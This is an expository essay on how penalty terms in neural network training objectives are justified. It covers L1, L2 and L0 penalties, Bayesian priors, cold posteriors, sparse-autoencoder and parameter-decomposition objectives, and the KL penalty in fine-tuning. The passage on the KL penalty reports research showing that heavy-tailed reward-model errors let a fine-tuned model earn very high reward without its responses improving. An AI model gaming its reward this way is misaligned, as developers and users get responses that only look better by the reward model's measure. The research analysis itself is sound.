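# How penalty terms in neural network training objectives are justified

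## What a penalty term does and what its justification must explain

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, so as to make one quantity as small as possible. That quantity is the training objective. Its main part measures misfit, for instance the squared difference between the values a network predicts and the values in the training data. Designers often add terms that have nothing to do with misfit and that make some solutions cost more than others: solutions with large weights, or functions that oscillate quickly, or networks in which many units are active at once. Such an addition is a penalty term, or regulariser. With one penalty the objective is

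$$J(\theta) = M(\theta; \text{data}) + \lambda\,\Omega(\theta)$$

where θ stands for all the numbers that training can change, M is the misfit and Ω is the penalty. The coefficient λ, a number at or above zero, sets the exchange rate between the two. At λ = 0 only the fit counts. As λ grows, a solution with a low penalty can win even though it fits the data worse.

Three penalties on a list of weights w come up constantly:

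- L2 is the sum of the squares, Σ wᵢ². (Strictly, the L2 norm is the square root of this sum, but machine learning usage attaches the name to the squared version.)
- L1 is the sum of the absolute values, Σ |wᵢ|.
- L0 is the number of weights that are not zero.

Adding a penalty term changes which solution training returns, so the term needs a justification. Often the justification given is that results improved. Whether there is a better one, and how much of the formula it explains, depends on the term's purpose.

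### Why the data leave the solution open

The oldest use of a penalty is to pick one solution when many fit the data equally well. An exercise in the *Weight Decay* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* has a linear model with 200 weights and only 20 training examples. The weights can therefore move in 180 independent directions without changing any prediction on the training set. The usual formula for the best-fitting weights requires the inverse of a matrix built from the inputs, which does not exist here. An L2 penalty adds a positive number to every entry on the matrix's diagonal, which makes the matrix invertible and the answer unique. Andrey Tikhonov made the method known through his work on integral equations, and Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced it to statistics in 1970 as ridge regression.

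Fitting the training data can also change the weights in ways that aren't useful. Suppose a classifier that outputs probabilities has found weights that separate two classes perfectly. Doubling every weight keeps the separation perfect and raises the probability of the training labels, so gradient descent, which repeatedly takes small steps to lower the objective, keeps enlarging the weights indefinitely. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, gives this as a case where an L2 penalty makes gradient descent stop, because the weights stop growing once the improvement in fit no longer exceeds the increase in the penalty.

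Problems with a unique but unreliable best fit are more common than either. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a model that takes readings from two noisy thermometers hung side by side. The weights (1, 1) and (501, −499) both sum to 2, so they give nearly the same predictions as long as the thermometers agree. If the small differences between the readings line up with noise in the training labels, the extreme pair fits slightly better and then fails badly on new readings. The L2 penalty is 2 for the first pair and 500,002 for the second, so even a tiny λ gives the first pair the lower penalized loss.

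### Two identical inputs

Without noise, the two thermometers give the same reading, x. Suppose the target is 2x. The model predicts (w₁ + w₂)x, so every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits perfectly, and only the penalty distinguishes these pairs.

| Weights | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| (3, −1) | 10 | 4 | 2 |

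The L2 penalty is lowest for the even split (1, 1). L0 is lowest when all the weight is on one input, regardless of which. L1 is higher for pairs with opposite signs, such as (3, −1), but is the same for all non-negative splits. Although L1 is known for producing zeros, and often does when inputs differ, it doesn't favour them when the inputs are exact duplicates.

Those are the perfect fits with the smallest penalties, which training approaches as λ approaches zero. A larger λ worsens the fit. If x² averages 1 over the data, the misfit is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², and the L2 solution sets both weights to 2/(2 + λ). At λ = 2 that gives (0.5, 0.5), whose sum is half of what a perfect fit requires. L1 at λ = 2 also reduces the sum to 1, again with any non-negative split. L0, by contrast, keeps (2, 0) or (0, 2) at full size until λ reaches 4, above which setting both weights to zero minimizes the objective.

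In a linear model, L2 multiplies the unpenalised solution along each independent direction in weight space by μ/(μ + λ), where μ measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. The thermometer readings rise and fall together, and their difference hardly varies, so L2 barely changes the sum of the weights but removes nearly all of the difference between 501 and −499. When the inputs are uncorrelated, L1 instead moves each weight towards zero by a fixed distance and stops at zero, so weights already within that distance of zero become exactly zero.

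Recording the second input in a unit half as large doubles its readings. The quantity measured is the same, but the perfect fits are now the pairs with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The old even split becomes (1, 0.5), with an L2 penalty of 1.25. The L2 penalty is now smallest at (0.4, 0.8), where it is 0.8 and the second input supplies 1.6 of the required 2. The L1 penalty, which had no single minimum before, is now smallest at (0, 1), where it is 1, compared with 2 at (2, 0). Only L0 gives the same answer as before, since a count does not depend on units.

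L2 and L1 penalties depend on the units chosen for the inputs. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the example of re-expressing one input in millimetres instead of metres, which divides its weight by 1,000 and its L2 penalty by a million. The standard remedy is to rescale every input to the same spread before training. This makes the result independent of the units, but it assumes that one standard deviation of any input should be treated the same as one standard deviation of any other. The same reasoning explains why practitioners usually exempt the bias, the constant that a model adds to its output. Its size depends on whether the target is in Kelvin or Celsius, and pulling it towards zero would only shift the predictions.

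### Penalties and constraints

Instead of penalising Ω, a designer can cap it by minimising the misfit subject to Ω(θ) ≤ k. In the two-weight example, before the change of units, the L2 penalty with λ = 2 gives (0.5, 0.5), whose squares sum to 0.5. Capping the sum of squares at 0.5 gives the same pair. Any solution that minimises misfit plus penalty also has the lowest misfit among all solutions with no larger penalty, so it solves a capped problem. The converse, that every cap has a matching λ, holds under mild technical conditions when misfit and penalty are both convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. Even then, the relation between λ and k depends on the misfit, so a good reason for a particular cap is not enough to determine λ.

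The correspondence between penalties and caps fails for L0, which is not convex. Suppose two inputs each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the target is 5(x₁ − x₂). The mean squared error is 10 with both weights at zero, 9 with the best single weight, and 0 with both weights in use. An L0 penalty adds λ for each non-zero weight, so the totals become 10, 9 + λ and 2λ. The single-weight solution has a lower total than the zero-weight solution only if λ is below 1, and a lower total than the two-weight solution only if λ is above 9. No λ meets both conditions, so the penalty never selects the single-weight solution, although a cap of one non-zero weight does.

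The misfit of a neural network is also not convex, so training may stop at a local minimum. According to *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a penalty on weight size can trap a network in a local minimum with "dead units", whose weights are so small that they contribute almost nothing, even when larger weights would reduce the misfit substantially. A cap that training enforces by shrinking weights only when they exceed it does not affect small weights, so it avoids this problem. A penalty and a cap that are equivalent in theory can therefore produce different networks.

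### Three jobs for an added term

One use of a penalty is to favor some solutions over others. The L2 term in the thermometer problem does this, and the error on new readings provides an outside check on whether it favored good ones.

A penalty term can also help the optimiser. When a classifier's weights grow without end, something has to stop the training, whatever anyone believes about how large the weights should be. In principle, a better optimiser or an instruction to stop early could replace a term that does only this job. Many terms do both jobs. The best-known example is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step.

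The remaining job is to define what the search is for. This is usually the case in interpretability research, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs and has no list of correct answers to compare with.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the most familiar case. When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent, active on some inputs and zero on the rest. Since the dictionary has more entries than the list has numbers, many different sums can reproduce the same activations. A classic form of the objective therefore adds to the reconstruction error an L1 penalty on how strongly the latents are active, so that a few of them account for each input. The assumption behind this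 penalty predates SAEs. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) include among their general-purpose assumptions about the world that only a small fraction of the possible factors matter for any one observation. They credit Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996) with the proposal to represent this by features that are often zero. In an SAE, the penalty helps determine what counts as a feature of the network, rather than only choosing among known answers, because in practice the features are taken to be whatever this objective returns.

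Parameter decomposition applies a similar idea to the weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says that an SAE decodes "the inputs and outputs of computations on the dataset", which leaves the computation unexplained. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes a different aim, which is to split a network's parameters into components that sum to the original, are as simple as possible, and of which as few as possible are necessary on any input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), presents the latest version of the method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder. Each subcomponent responds to a single direction in its input and produces a single direction of output. A separately trained function assigns each subcomponent a causal importance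 between 0 and 1 on each input. A subcomponent with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without affecting the network's output, while one with importance 1 has to stay. Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and obtained about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which 205 on average were active at any position in a text.

Their objective has five terms, each with its own coefficient:

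| Term | What raises it | Property it should produce |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Output changes under the most damaging removals an optimiser can find | Faithfulness to the network's mechanisms |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Output changes under random removals | Faithfulness to the network's mechanisms |
| Importance minimality | High causal importances on an input | Few subcomponents needed at a time |
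| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter on many inputs | Simplicity of each subcomponent |
| Delta-L2 | A large remainder | Subcomponents that sum to the original weights |

The two reconstruction terms measure misfit, and the other three are penalties. The minimality terms are part of the definition of the target, so changing them changes what "subcomponent" means. The Delta-L2 term looks more like an aid, since the remainder already makes the sum exact, and Bushnaq and colleagues call it auxiliary. Adversarial reconstruction and the frequency penalty are the main additions since the 2025 method. A later paper, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), condenses the objective into three parts, which keep the decomposition close to the original weights, make it robust to removals, and keep the importances sparse. That summary does not list the frequency penalty separately, though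 the penalty's inventors gave it a separate purpose.

### Four questions for a justification

A full justification would explain why to penalise at all, why to penalise this quantity, why the penalty has this functional form, and why it has this coefficient. Answering one of these questions seldom answers the others.

Having too few examples is a good reason to use a penalty, but it doesn't explain why the penalty should be on distance from zero. Training needs some way to choose among the perfect fits, and an L2 penalty on the distance from any fixed point would provide one. *Regularization for Deep Learning* notes this in a footnote and defends zero as the sensible default when we don't know whether the right value is positive or negative.

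The choice of which quantity to penalize is harder to defend. *Weight Decay*, in an earlier edition of *Dive into Deep Learning*, starts from the intuition that the simplest function is the one that always returns zero, and that a function's complexity is its distance from that one. It says there is "no single right answer" to how that distance should be measured. The size of the weights is one proxy for it. In a linear model, the weights are the function's slopes once the units are fixed, but in a deep network the connection between the weights and the function is much less direct.

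The same edition justifies the penalty's functional form partly by an empirical claim and partly by convenience. It prefers L2 to L1 because L2 penalizes large weights heavily and so spreads reliance over many inputs, which may protect against a measurement error in any one of them. This claim could be false in a given problem. It squares the norm for computational convenience, which doesn't change the result in the two-weight example because (1, 1) has the smallest norm with or without the square. The choice of function does matter in VPD's frequency penalty, where a logarithm affects how the penalty is divided between rare and common subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they "are not confident this choice is optimal", and express the same doubt about their other terms. Two theories provide ways to derive the form instead of choosing it. One treats a penalty as a prior, a probability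 distribution over solutions fixed before anyone sees the data, and the other treats it as the number of bits needed to describe a solution.

Practitioners usually choose the coefficient λ by training with several values and keeping the one with the lowest error on validation data, examples held back from training. This is reasonable when the goal is prediction, because the validation error is independent of the penalty. A term that defines what the search is for has no such check. Bushnaq and colleagues judge a decomposition chiefly by its adversarial reconstruction loss and by the number of subcomponents active per input, but the objective already includes the first and has another term meant to reduce the second. They also use tests independent of the objective, such as whether people can make sense of the subcomponents and whether editing one changes the model as expected, but these seem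 too coarse to determine five coefficients.

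## Penalties as prior beliefs

Write p(w) for the prior on a model's weights w, and p(D | w) for the likelihood, the probability that a model with those weights gives to the data D. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution that a consistent reasoner should hold afterwards:

$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

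$$-\ln p(w\mid D) = -\ln p(D\mid w) - \ln p(w) + \ln p(D)$$

The last term is the same for all weights, so the weights with the highest posterior density, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, are those that minimise the sum of the other two terms. Of these, −ln p(D | w) measures misfit, and −ln p(w) is a penalty that is large for weights the prior makes implausible.

### From a distribution to a formula

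To get L2, assume that each target yᵢ equals the network's prediction f(xᵢ; w) plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². Assume also that each weight comes independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². Leaving out constants, the sum to minimise is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i \big(y_i-f(x_i;w)\big)^2+\frac{1}{2\tau^2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

Multiplying everything by 2σ² doesn't move the minimum, and it leaves

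$$\sum_i \big(y_i-f(x_i;w)\big)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

This is squared error plus an L2 penalty with λ = σ²/τ². λ is larger when the data are noisier or when the belief that the weights are near zero is stronger. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ = 0.5 and the prior on the weights has a standard deviation of τ = 1, λ is 0.25. Reducing τ to 0.1 raises λ to 25.

A Laplace prior has the density e^(−|w|/b)/(2b), which comes to a sharp point at zero. Its negative logarithm is |w|/b plus a constant, so the same steps give an L1 penalty with λ = 2σ²/b. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1, b is about 0.71, and with the same noise λ is also about 0.71.

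A prior belief about the weights gives the reason for a penalty and determines what to penalise, with which function and how strongly. This justification therefore depends on whether the belief itself can be defended.

### Dividing by the number of examples

The λ in this derivation applies to a misfit summed over the examples. Most training code averages it instead. Dividing the whole objective by the number of examples n gives

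$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,\tau^2}$$

With noise variance 0.25 and prior variance 1, λ should be 0.0025 for 100 examples and 0.000025 for 10,000, because the prior belief about the weights stays the same while there is more data to weigh against it. Conversely, any choice of λ implies a prior belief about the weights. In the two-thermometer example, an L2 penalty with λ = 2 on the average loss cut both weights from 1 to 0.5. With 100 examples and the same noise, that λ corresponds to a prior standard deviation of about 0.035, so a weight of 1 would lie 28 standard deviations from zero.

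For classifiers, the misfit is usually the cross-entropy, which is already a negative log likelihood, and the penalty is −(1/n) ln p(w). In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) trained a baseline network on 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, with an L2 coefficient of 0.002. If the coefficient multiplies the plain sum of squares, it equals 1/(2nτ²), so the prior variance τ² is 0.005 and the standard deviation is about 0.07. The standard normal prior in their Bayesian experiments would correspond to a coefficient of 0.00001, which is 200 times smaller.

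The 1/n rule applies only to parameters that all the examples share. An SAE's latents take new values on every input, so each new example adds its own penalty as well as its own misfit. A prior on the latents therefore gives a penalty coefficient that stays constant as the dataset grows.

### Choosing the prior's width from the training data

The derivation replaces the choice of λ with the choice of a noise variance and a prior variance. David MacKay's evidence framework of 1992 estimates both from the training data. Training error can't do this alone, because the widest prior always permits the closest fit. MacKay used the marginal likelihood, also known as the evidence:

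$$p(D\mid\tau)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w\mid\tau)\,dw$$

The marginal likelihood is the probability of the data given τ, the width of the prior, averaged over all the weights the prior allows. It peaks at an intermediate τ, because a prior that is too narrow gives almost no probability to weights that fit the data, while one that is too wide spreads its probability over a vast range of weights, most of which fit badly.

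Suppose a model has 100 weights and the data contain four direct measurements of each, with noise variance 1, so the average for each weight has an error variance of 0.25. If the 100 averages have a mean square of 1.25, noise accounts for 0.25 and real variation among the weights accounts for the remaining 1. The marginal likelihood, which is calculated without validation data, then peaks at a prior variance of τ² = 1. This makes λ on the summed loss equal to 1, and the MAP estimate multiplies each average by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. If the mean square were only 0.26, the peak would be at τ² = 0.01, λ would be 100, and the MAP estimate would multiply each average by about 0.04.

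Under MacKay's general rule, τ² is the sum of the squared MAP weights divided by the number of weights that the data determine, where each weight counts as its shrinkage factor. When the mean square is 1.25, the sum and the count are both 80, so τ² is again 1.

The integral has no closed form for a neural network. MacKay used Laplace's approximation, which replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the MAP estimate and matched to the curvature there. The marginal likelihood is then roughly the likelihood at that estimate multiplied by an "Occam factor", the width of the posterior divided by the width of the prior. If the prior gives one weight a range of 10 and the data narrow it to 0.1, that weight contributes a factor of 0.01.

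Computing the curvature of a large network takes a lot of computation, and for decades most practitioners used validation data instead. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made the method practical by approximating the curvature and updating the prior variances during training. They gave each layer its own variance, tuning up to about 400 such settings in one network, which would be impractical with a search over validation scores. On CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, a convolutional network reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 77.4% when cross-validation set the prior. The method added about as much computation as one extra training run. Its results depended on the approximation used. On handwritten digits, a fully connected network did slightly worse than its cross-validated counterpart with the least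 computationally demanding approximation, and slightly better with a more detailed approximation. On yacht, a small regression dataset, all versions of the method did worse than the best cross-validated baseline.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, object that a high marginal likelihood does not guarantee good predictions. They write the marginal likelihood as the product of each training example's probability given the examples before it, with the first example's probability coming from the prior alone. The early factors count as much as the late ones, although only the late ones resemble predictions by a trained model. A model with a wide prior can therefore predict the early examples badly, learn fast, and end up predicting better than a model with a narrow prior and a higher marginal likelihood.

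Choosing λ by marginal likelihood can make it too large. Suppose the best weights are large, small weights fit moderately well, and weights in between fit terribly. A prior broad enough to make the best weights plausible also covers the terrible ones, so until there are enough data, the marginal likelihood favours a larger λ, which concentrates the prior on the small weights. The method can also overfit if the search includes a prior concentrated on one overfitted solution, because that prior has a very high marginal likelihood.

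Laplace's approximation adds its own errors. In a toy problem by Lotfi and colleagues, the data depend on sin(w), so equally good values of w recur every 2π. Widening the prior takes in more of these values and leaves the true marginal likelihood roughly constant, but the approximation counts only one of them, so its estimate keeps falling as the prior widens. Neural networks also have many equivalent solutions, and Lotfi and colleagues conclude that Laplace's approximation to the marginal likelihood is unsuited to architecture search and hyperparameter tuning in modern deep learning. The method evidently works in some settings, since Immer and colleagues had found a rank correlation of 97% between marginal likelihood and test accuracy across some 40 networks on each of two image datasets. Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the marginal likelihood's early factors and scoring only the later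 examples, given the earlier ones. The later examples then serve much like held-out data, which MacKay's method did not need.

### How little the reading rules out

A penalty Ω corresponds to a prior whenever the integral of e^(−λΩ) over all weights is finite. The prior is e^(−λΩ) divided by that integral, and its MAP estimate minimises misfit plus λΩ. A designer can therefore choose the penalty first and derive the prior belief from it.

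Statisticians sometimes openly justify a prior by the properties of the penalty it produces. *Generalized double Pareto shrinkage* (2011) introduces a prior whose penalty grows with the logarithm of a coefficient's size. The paper assesses that penalty against three criteria from Jianqing Fan and Runze Li: it should leave large coefficients almost unchanged, set small ones to exactly zero, and let the estimates vary continuously with the data. These are good reasons to use the penalty, but they concern how the estimator behaves, so someone who had never heard of the prior could accept all of them. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) complain more generally that although many penalties can be recast as priors, no unifying principle determines their shape or weight, so designers return to cross-validation.

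Interpreting a penalty as a prior adds a way to test it, because one can draw weights from the prior and look at the resulting functions. Wenzel and colleagues drew weights for a 20-layer image classifier from a standard normal prior, and each resulting network put nearly all the training images into the same few classes. This doesn't match what anyone believes about image classifiers before training one. The test can reject a prior, although many different priors would pass. Andrew Gordon Wilson and Pavel Izmailov replied in 2020 that tuning the prior's variance is enough to solve this particular problem.

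### The best weights depend on how one describes them

A probability density measures probability per unit of length, so stretching the scale changes the density. This can move its highest point, even if the belief and the data stay the same.

A coin has an unknown probability p of heads. Someone who finds all values of p equally plausible tosses it once and gets heads. The posterior density of p is then proportional to p, which is highest at p = 1, so the MAP estimate is a coin that always lands heads.

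Classifiers usually work with log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), instead of p. Converting the flat prior over p to a density over z means multiplying it by dp/dz, which is p(1 − p). After the toss, the posterior density over z is proportional to p²(1 − p), so the MAP estimate is p = 2/3 instead of the p = 1 obtained when p is the parameter. The penalty changes too. The flat prior adds nothing to the objective when the parameter is p, but it adds −ln p − ln(1 − p) when the parameter is z. This is close to |z| when z is far from zero, so it acts something like an L1 penalty on the log-odds.

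Probabilities don't have this problem. The posterior probability that the next toss lands heads is 2/3 in either description, because it averages over all values of p instead of picking the one with the highest density. A Bayesian can fairly reply that the fault lies with the MAP estimate and not with priors. But minimising misfit plus a penalty also finds the point of highest density, so the problem still applies to penalties.

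Averaging doesn't settle which description should get the simple prior, either. Duersch and Catanach fitted polynomials to a small dataset, with a standard normal prior on the coefficients. They got different predictions when they wrote the polynomials in ordinary powers of x than when they used Chebyshev polynomials, another basis for the same functions. The two priors have the same formula but express different beliefs about functions, so the claim that small weights are more plausible has no definite meaning unless it specifies which weights.

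### One penalty, two priors

An estimate can minimise squared error plus φ(x) even if whoever computed it did not believe in the prior e^(−φ(x)). Gribonval (2011), in *Should penalized least squares regression be interpreted as Maximum A Posteriori estimation?*, showed this for the removal of Gaussian noise from a signal. A natural estimate there is the posterior mean, the average of all possible signals weighted by their posterior probability, because it has the lowest expected squared error. He proved that for every prior, the posterior mean also minimises squared error plus some penalty, and that reading this penalty as a negative log prior generally gives the wrong prior.

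A small case makes the mismatch plain. Let x be either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and observe y = x + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The posterior mean works out as tanh(y), which always lies between −1 and 1. The same estimate comes from minimising ½(y − x)² + φ(x), where

$$\varphi(x)=\tfrac12\big[(1+x)\ln(1+x)+(1-x)\ln(1-x)\big]-\tfrac12x^2$$

between −1 and 1, and φ is infinite elsewhere. (Setting the derivative to zero gives artanh(x) = y.) This penalty is lowest at x = 0 and rises to about 0.19 at ±1. Read as a negative log prior, it expresses the belief that x is most likely to be near 0. The actual prior gives 0 no probability at all.

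The two readings agree for L2, since a Gaussian posterior has its mean and its highest point in the same place. Gribonval (2012), in *Reconciling “priors” and “priors” without prejudice?*, points out that every penalty obtained from a posterior mean in this way is smooth, whereas L1 has a corner at zero, so no prior makes the L1 solution a posterior mean. Gribonval's longer paper of the same title extends the link between posterior means and penalties beyond noise removal to general linear problems. *Bayesian $l_0$-regularized Least Squares* (2017) applies the idea to a spike-and-slab prior, which gives each coefficient a positive probability of being exactly zero, and obtains a penalty that is typically not convex.

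L1 can be interpreted only as MAP estimation with a Laplace prior, which describes sparse weights badly. A draw from a Laplace distribution has zero probability of being exactly zero. Among many draws, the largest tenth by absolute value account for about 60% of the sum of squares, compared with 44% for a Gaussian, so Laplace draws are more uneven but still far from sparse. The zeros in an L1 solution come from the sharp point in the prior density at zero, combined with the choice to report the posterior's maximum.

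Belief that the unknowns follow a Laplace distribution is a weak justification for L1, though L1 has other, good ones. Gribonval reports a result, proved with Volkan Cevher and Mike Davies, about using m random linear measurements to recover N unknowns drawn from a Laplace distribution. Least squares, which chooses the solution with the smallest sum of squares, beats L1 and every other sparse method unless m exceeds roughly 0.15N.

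### Cold posteriors

Despite the objections to MAP estimates, the usual priors may be sound, and networks may just need to average over the posterior. Wenzel and colleagues tested this by drawing samples from the posteriors of two networks and averaging the samples' predictions. They also tried altered posteriors, p(w | D)^(1/T), where T is a temperature. Setting T = 1 gives the posterior from Bayes' rule, while T = 0.1 is equivalent to counting every example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

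If the prior and likelihood were right, T = 1 should have given the best predictions on average, but its predictions were worse than those of a single network trained in the ordinary way. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved markedly below T = 0.1 and stayed high down to T = 0.0001. For a network classifying IMDB film reviews, the best range was roughly 0.01 to 0.2. Wenzel and colleagues called this the cold posterior effect. Their sampler seemed accurate enough, since on artificial data drawn from the prior it agreed with a more exact method and T = 1 gave the best predictions. Changing the variance of the Gaussian prior didn't remove the effect. They suspected the prior but couldn't show that it was the only cause.

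Aitchison (2020), in *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks*, attributes cold posteriors mainly to the likelihood. The makers of image datasets discard ambiguous pictures. If a picture enters the dataset only when S people independently choose the same label, the probability of that label is one person's probability of choosing it, raised to the power S. Each example then carries the evidence of S labels, but the standard likelihood counts only one. A temperature near 1/S corrects for this.

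Aitchison tested this with a version of CIFAR-10 in which about 50 people labelled each of 10,000 images. The cold posterior effect was strong when he trained on the original single labels and nearly disappeared when he trained on all 50. Fifty labels make the likelihood fifty times stronger, so using them resembles lowering the temperature. Aitchison accepts this but replies that a Bayesian must condition on all the data. Two other results are harder to explain as a change in temperature. Adding random errors to the labels weakened the effect and eventually reversed it, and in a set of galaxy photographs, the effect was much stronger for the images volunteers agreed on most.

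Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) likewise argue in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty* that common priors overestimate the noise in such labels. They show that in regression with Gaussian processes, which put a prior directly on functions, the posterior at any temperature corresponds to an ordinary posterior under a modified prior. There is no such direct equivalence for classification.

Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, used a sampler that needed far more computation and found that networks did nearly as well as possible at T = 1. They attributed the benefit of low temperatures in earlier experiments largely to a different cause, data augmentation, which is the practice of training on shifted and mirrored copies of each image. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian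 Classification*, explained why augmentation would matter. A sampler that picks a random variant of each image at each step still counts the image only once, so each variant counts as only a small fraction of an observation. This weakens the likelihood, and a low temperature restores its strength.

Kapoor and colleagues also identify a weakness in the standard classification likelihood, which has no equivalent of the noise variance that a designer can set in regression. With 100 classes and a uniform prior over the predicted probabilities, a single label raises the expected probability of the right class to only 2/101, about 2%. They replaced this likelihood with one in which the designer states how noisy the labels are. With T = 1 and augmentation left on, the new likelihood matched or beat cold posteriors.

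Augmentation doesn't obviously explain the result on film reviews, and published experiments have given conflicting results on whether the effect occurs there at all. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) repeated the test on the same kind of network and data and found a strong effect when a Gaussian approximated the posterior but only a very mild one with sampling, so crude approximation is another cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the resulting posterior underfits, and that cold posteriors are proper posteriors for another prior and likelihood. *Priors Matter* (2025) reported that lower temperatures also helped agents learning to play simple video games, a task with no curated labels.

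The evidence against the Gaussian prior is thus weaker than it first appeared, but the replies make the formula λ = σ²/(nτ²) harder to apply, because n must count independent examples. If each image carries the evidence of S labels, or augmentation turns it into several examples, n should be some multiple of the number of images, and nobody knows the multiple. Immer and colleagues simply multiplied the likelihood by 5 when they used augmentation. Aitchison found that strengthening the likelihood relative to the prior greatly improved MAP estimates too, and he calls it common knowledge, though hard to source, that good weight-decay coefficients are much smaller than a sensible prior implies. This isn't true of every network, since the baseline coefficient of 0.002 on CIFAR-10 implied a variance of 0.005, which exactly matches the variance he considers sensible (2 divided by a unit's number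 of inputs) for a unit with 400 inputs.

### Dropout and a prior that fits no posterior

Sometimes a method is given a Bayesian interpretation only after it has been introduced, and the interpretation fails when examined closely. Dropout multiplies parts of a network by random noise during training, which discourages reliance on any one of them. In 2015, Diederik Kingma, Tim Salimans and Max Welling presented a version with Gaussian noise as Bayesian inference and called it variational dropout.

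Variational inference fits a simple distribution q(w) to the posterior by minimising the average misfit under q plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the prior p(w). The KL divergence is the average of ln(q/p) over draws from q, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Gaussian dropout has no penalty on the average size of the weights. To derive it from variational inference, Kingma and colleagues chose a prior to match, proportional to 1/|w|, so that the KL term doesn't depend on that size.

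This prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite. *Variational Bayesian dropout: pitfalls and fixes* (Jiri Hron, Alexander Matthews and Zoubin Ghahramani, 2018) showed that the likelihood doesn't rule out the region where the total diverges, as it can with harmless improper priors. A network usually still gives the data a positive probability when one of its weights is zero. Near that point the likelihood is almost constant while 1/|w| has infinite area, so their product can't be scaled to a total of 1, and there is no posterior for dropout to approximate. The prior therefore doesn't explain any improvement in predictions from Gaussian dropout. The paper concluded that the algorithm works only because the variational formulation cancels some of these problems.

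### The KL penalty in fine-tuning

The Bayesian reading does better with a penalty used on language models. In fine-tuning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model to earn a high reward r(x) for its responses x. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model π₀, so the adjusted model π maximises

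$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that this is more than a restraint on training. Define

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π* shows that the objective equals β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Since Z doesn't depend on π, the best possible model is π* itself. Its formula is Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the likelihood. Suppose the original model gives one response with probability 0.9 and another with 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1. At β = 0.5 the second response rises to about 0.45. At β = 0.1 it rises to over 0.999.

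The match is exact, and it explains why the penalty is a KL divergence in this direction: that form follows from having a posterior of this kind as the target, while a squared difference between the two models' weights does not. It also explains why removing the penalty is a mistake for anyone who wants varied responses. With β = 0, the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward.

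The derivation doesn't justify treating e^(r/β) as a likelihood. Doing so assumes that the reward model is right about how much better one response is than another. The choice of β, which converts units of reward into units of evidence, also remains free. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under any exponential distribution, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward at a tiny KL divergence without its responses improving.

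Suppose the original model's responses have probability 1/t² of earning a reward above t. Rewards above 10,000 then have probability 10⁻⁸. Moving 1% of the new model's responses into that group adds at least about 100 to the average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.13. Moving 0.1% of responses to rewards above a million adds about 1,000, at a divergence of 0.02. If the probability were e^(−t) instead, an exponential tail, the first change would produce a divergence of about 100.

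For heavy-tailed rewards, the sum Z is infinite, so the posterior π* doesn't exist, much as variational dropout has no posterior. A real model with a limit on response length has finitely many responses and a finite Z, but a few rare, overrated responses can still dominate Z. Kwa and colleagues examined several open reward models and found that their tails appeared light, so this failure may be uncommon at present. The KL penalty can't prevent it, because the error is in the likelihood.

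## Penalties as description lengths

Another way to derive a penalty is to count the bits in a message. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best model is the one that gives the shortest message encoding both the model and the data. Misfit and penalty are then both measured in bits, so no coefficient λ is needed to convert one into the other. The number of bits depends on the code, although it looks more objective than a prior belief.

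### Codes and probabilities

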